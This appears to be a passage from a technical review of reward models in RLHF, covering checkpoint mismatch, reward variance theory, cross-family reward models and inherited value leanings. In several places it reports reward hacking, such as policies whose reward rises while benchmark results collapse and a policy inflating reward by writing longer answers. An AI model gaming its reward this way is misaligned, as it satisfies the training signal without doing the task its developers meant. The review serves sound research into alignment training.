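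Some of these reward models differ only in their starting checkpoint. Among those trained for one pass through the Tulu data at the same learning rate, two that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, while one that started from Llama Instruct led to 56.4. With both datasets, the scores were 60.4 for Tulu and 54.5 and 55.8 for Llama. Starting from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu therefore lowered scores by roughly 3 to 6 points.

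Mismatched training prompts caused a smaller drop in the Skywork rows. PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference data, which a reward model trained only on Skywork data had not seen. With the other settings equal, the score was 58.5, a loss of 1 to 2 points. The Tulu data also contain answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so unfamiliar answers may have mattered as much as unfamiliar prompts. But unfamiliarity cannot explain the score of 56.4, because that Llama-based reward model had trained on the same prompts and answers as its Tulu counterparts.

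### Two versions of one model

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because PPO is harder to set up with a different one, and this excluded their Qwen-based reward models. The experiment shows that sharing a model family was not enough, but it did not test a reward model and policy from different families.

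The reward model did not need to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy either. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the final version of Tulu 3 8B, which had already been through DPO and reinforcement learning, and they led to scores of 59.8 and 59.9. These shared the Allen Institute's fine-tuning with the policy, while the Llama-based ones lacked it.

The result comes from only one policy, and all three mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it could also reflect something peculiar to that checkpoint. A reverse experiment, with a Llama Instruct policy and Tulu-based reward models, would help rule this out.

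### Hacking, weak signal or poor tuning?

In the best-of-16 comparison, the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among answers that the same policy wrote before PPO training. They could evidently judge those answers, so the problem must come from what PPO did with their scores.

Reward hacking is one possible explanation. Best-of-16 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and PPO can move a policy much further from its starting point, toward answers that the reward model overrates. But Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, so if a policy had improved by 5 points and then collapsed, the table would show the improvement. Hacking could therefore explain the result only if it started early enough to prevent most of the gain.

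The scores may instead have been too close together for the policy to learn much from them. That would slow PPO down without affecting best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

A difference in the spread of scores can also leave the KL penalty poorly tuned, because the penalty competes with the reward. If one reward model's scores are a third as spread out as another's, the same penalty is in effect three times as strong. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the KL weight lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. That change would compensate for scores about two thirds as spread out, but not a third.

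Training curves could separate these explanations. Rising reward with stagnant test results would suggest hacking, while reward that barely moved would suggest a weak signal. The paper includes neither these curves nor the spread of the scores. *R-Align* (2026) gives clear evidence of hacking. It trained two Qwen3-8B policies, each with a different judge, and the judges had similar benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily for both policies, but one kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests while the other's results collapsed.

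A reward model can also do well in best-of-n and badly in PPO for reasons other than such a mismatch in fine-tuning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained a Llama 3.2 1B policy with reward models that all started from Llama 3.2 3B. Three of them, trained by different methods, did about equally well in best-of-n, but two of the three soon made the policy worse under PPO, which the paper attributes to hacking.

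### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The theory by Razin and colleagues makes the weak-signal explanation precise. It can be illustrated with a simplified policy that has one adjustable weight for each answer. Without a KL penalty, training changes the weight of an answer at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

If all likely answers score close to the average, every weight changes slowly. Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

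| Answer | True quality | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| D | 4 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.000125 | 0.085 |
| Initial rate of improvement in true quality | | 0.003 | 0.069 |

The second reward model puts B and C in the wrong order, but at first it improves the policy 22 times as fast as the first does. The last row comes from multiplying each answer's deviation from the average quality by its score's deviation from the average score, adding the four products and dividing by 16.

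Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 30 would solve the problem, and GRPO makes a similar correction when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so scale alone does not explain the differences they found.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward models' scores and −0.28 with their accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to one reward model, which the researchers built to rank every pair correctly with very little spread in its scores. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation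 of 0.94.

All the ordinary reward models in that experiment started from the policy's own checkpoint, so their differences came from training data. The variance was 0.63 when all the comparisons involved the policy's own answers and 0.31 when none did. The reward model with the higher variance was also more accurate on the policy's answers (66% compared with 59%) but less accurate on other models' answers (63% compared with 76%). This supports Meta's practice of collecting fresh comparisons, whichever checkpoint the reward model starts from.

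The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and a reward model gives the first a high score and everything else the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer can learn from this reward model, but a policy that only ever writes the second gets the same score every time and learns nothing. A reward model that gave the high score only to the second answer would suit the second policy but not the first.

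Razin and colleagues confirmed this dependence with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that produced the largest true gain varied from policy to policy. High variance alone did not produce the best policies. One Gemma-based reward model had the highest score variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own reward most, but it was too inaccurate.

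The theory fits the results in *RewardBench 2* well, but it is only a possible explanation until someone measures how much the Llama-based reward models' scores vary across the Tulu policy's answers.

A follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), shows that the harm from an error also depends on the policy. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, another that the policy was much more likely to write was worth 0.8, and all others were worth −1. With correct scores, the policy first settled on the 0.8 answer and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers scored that answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

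They also trained each of four policies, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Accuracy usually predicted the gain better when they left out errors in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average, but it remained a weak predictor.

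### Reward models from other families

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four policies with PPO, using public reward models from several developers. Their results do not fit the expectation that a reward model from another family would do even worse than a different fine-tune of the same base model, which can lower scores by up to 6 points. The table shows the change in average score over 20 benchmarks.

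| Policy | InternLM2 reward model, 7B | InternLM2 reward model, 20B | Skywork, 8B (built on Llama 3.1) | Skywork, 27B (built on Gemma 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +2.2 |

The Gemma-based reward model helped the Llama policy slightly more than the Llama-based one did. The Gemma-based model is also more than three times as large, which may have compensated for any mismatch.

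The two smaller reward models allow a fairer comparison on the InternLM and Llama policies, because each reward model is paired once with its own family and once with the other. The average gain was 1.6 points in the matched pairs and 1.1 in the mismatched ones. This half-point difference is weak evidence, and the InternLM policy belongs to a later generation than its reward models.

The difference is larger in coding than in the averages. Training with the InternLM reward models lowered the Llama policy's coding score by 11 to 12 points and both Qwen policies' scores by 1 to 6. The InternLM policy gained 4 points with the smaller reward model and stayed about level with the larger one. Mismatch seems to have hurt coding performance, but the Llama policy also lost 3 points when trained with the matching Llama-based reward model.

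These policies had already been extensively fine-tuned, and the four reward models raised their averages by at most 2.9 points, whereas the Tulu policy had room to gain 6 points. A penalty for mismatch would therefore be harder to see here.

Giving the evaluator more information had a much larger effect. Dou and colleagues built their own reward model on InternLM2.5 and had it compare each answer with a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter version raised the Llama policy's average by 9.0 points and the InternLM policy's by 6.7, so being built on InternLM did not prevent it from improving a Llama policy.

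*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment much like the one with 17 reward models. It also used 17 reward models, built on various base models, to train the same Tulu policy, but it trained the policy with GRPO. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%. A benchmark can apparently predict training results across base models if it tests what the training is meant to improve.

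The reward model's size can matter too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths were much more stable and accuracy on competition maths was about 3% higher.

### What a reward model inherits from its base

A reward model built on a different base may also have different values. Christian and colleagues traced the differences they found between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the underlying language models. They compared how likely a Llama and a Gemma model were to give each one-word answer to their "greatest thing ever" question. The log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities can serve as a reward, because it is the reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted this log ratio so that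 words neither model would produce did not count.

By this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The preference was present before any reward model training.

Preference training on about 77,000 comparisons only partly reduced the gap between a Llama and a Gemma reward model. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped changing about a third of the way through. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

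Christian and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models, so they did not measure how far a policy would adopt such leanings.

Reward models also tend to score text from their own base model or its close relatives higher. Malik and colleagues had Tulu-, Llama- and Qwen-based reward models rank answers from eight models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its relatives' answers higher than the other groups did, regardless of the preference data used for training. When all the answers come from the same policy, a bonus for that policy's own style mostly cancels out. But a Llama-based reward model might reward a Tulu policy for sounding more like Llama, which would be a form of hacking and could have contributed to the poor PPO results.

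However, preference data can matter more than the base model. *PoEM* (2026) tested how well other reward models could reproduce the scores of a large Llama-based reward model from Skywork. A weighted combination of five smaller Skywork models, built on Qwen and Llama but trained on the same preference data, explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores across answers to the same prompt. A combination of nine reward models from other developers explained 55%, though some of the gap arises because those nine were less accurate. Still, a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model trained on the same data may share more errors than one would expect from their different base models.

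### Why prompted judges may be different

Although the Llama-based reward models failed in PPO, some prompted judges from other families worked. Qwen policies learned about as well from Gemini and GPT-5.5 judges as from a large Qwen judge when all the judges had reference solutions.

Several differences could explain this. A prompted judge receives written instructions and sometimes a reference answer, while a typical reward model relies on what it learned from preference pairs. The judge also reads ordinary text, so its tokenizer does not matter. Its scale has fixed end points, so replacing one judge with another is less likely to accidentally change the strength of the KL penalty.

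Judges can still give a weak signal. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave the same rating to several answers to a prompt.

Fine-tuning a judge on preferences can raise the policy's peak rating without preventing a later decline. Raychev and colleagues compared fine-tuned judges with off-the-shelf ones, all with 4 billion parameters. When the judges gave only a verdict, fine-tuning roughly doubled the policy's peak Elo rating. When the judges reasoned first, fine-tuning also raised the peak, but by step 460 the rating of the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge.
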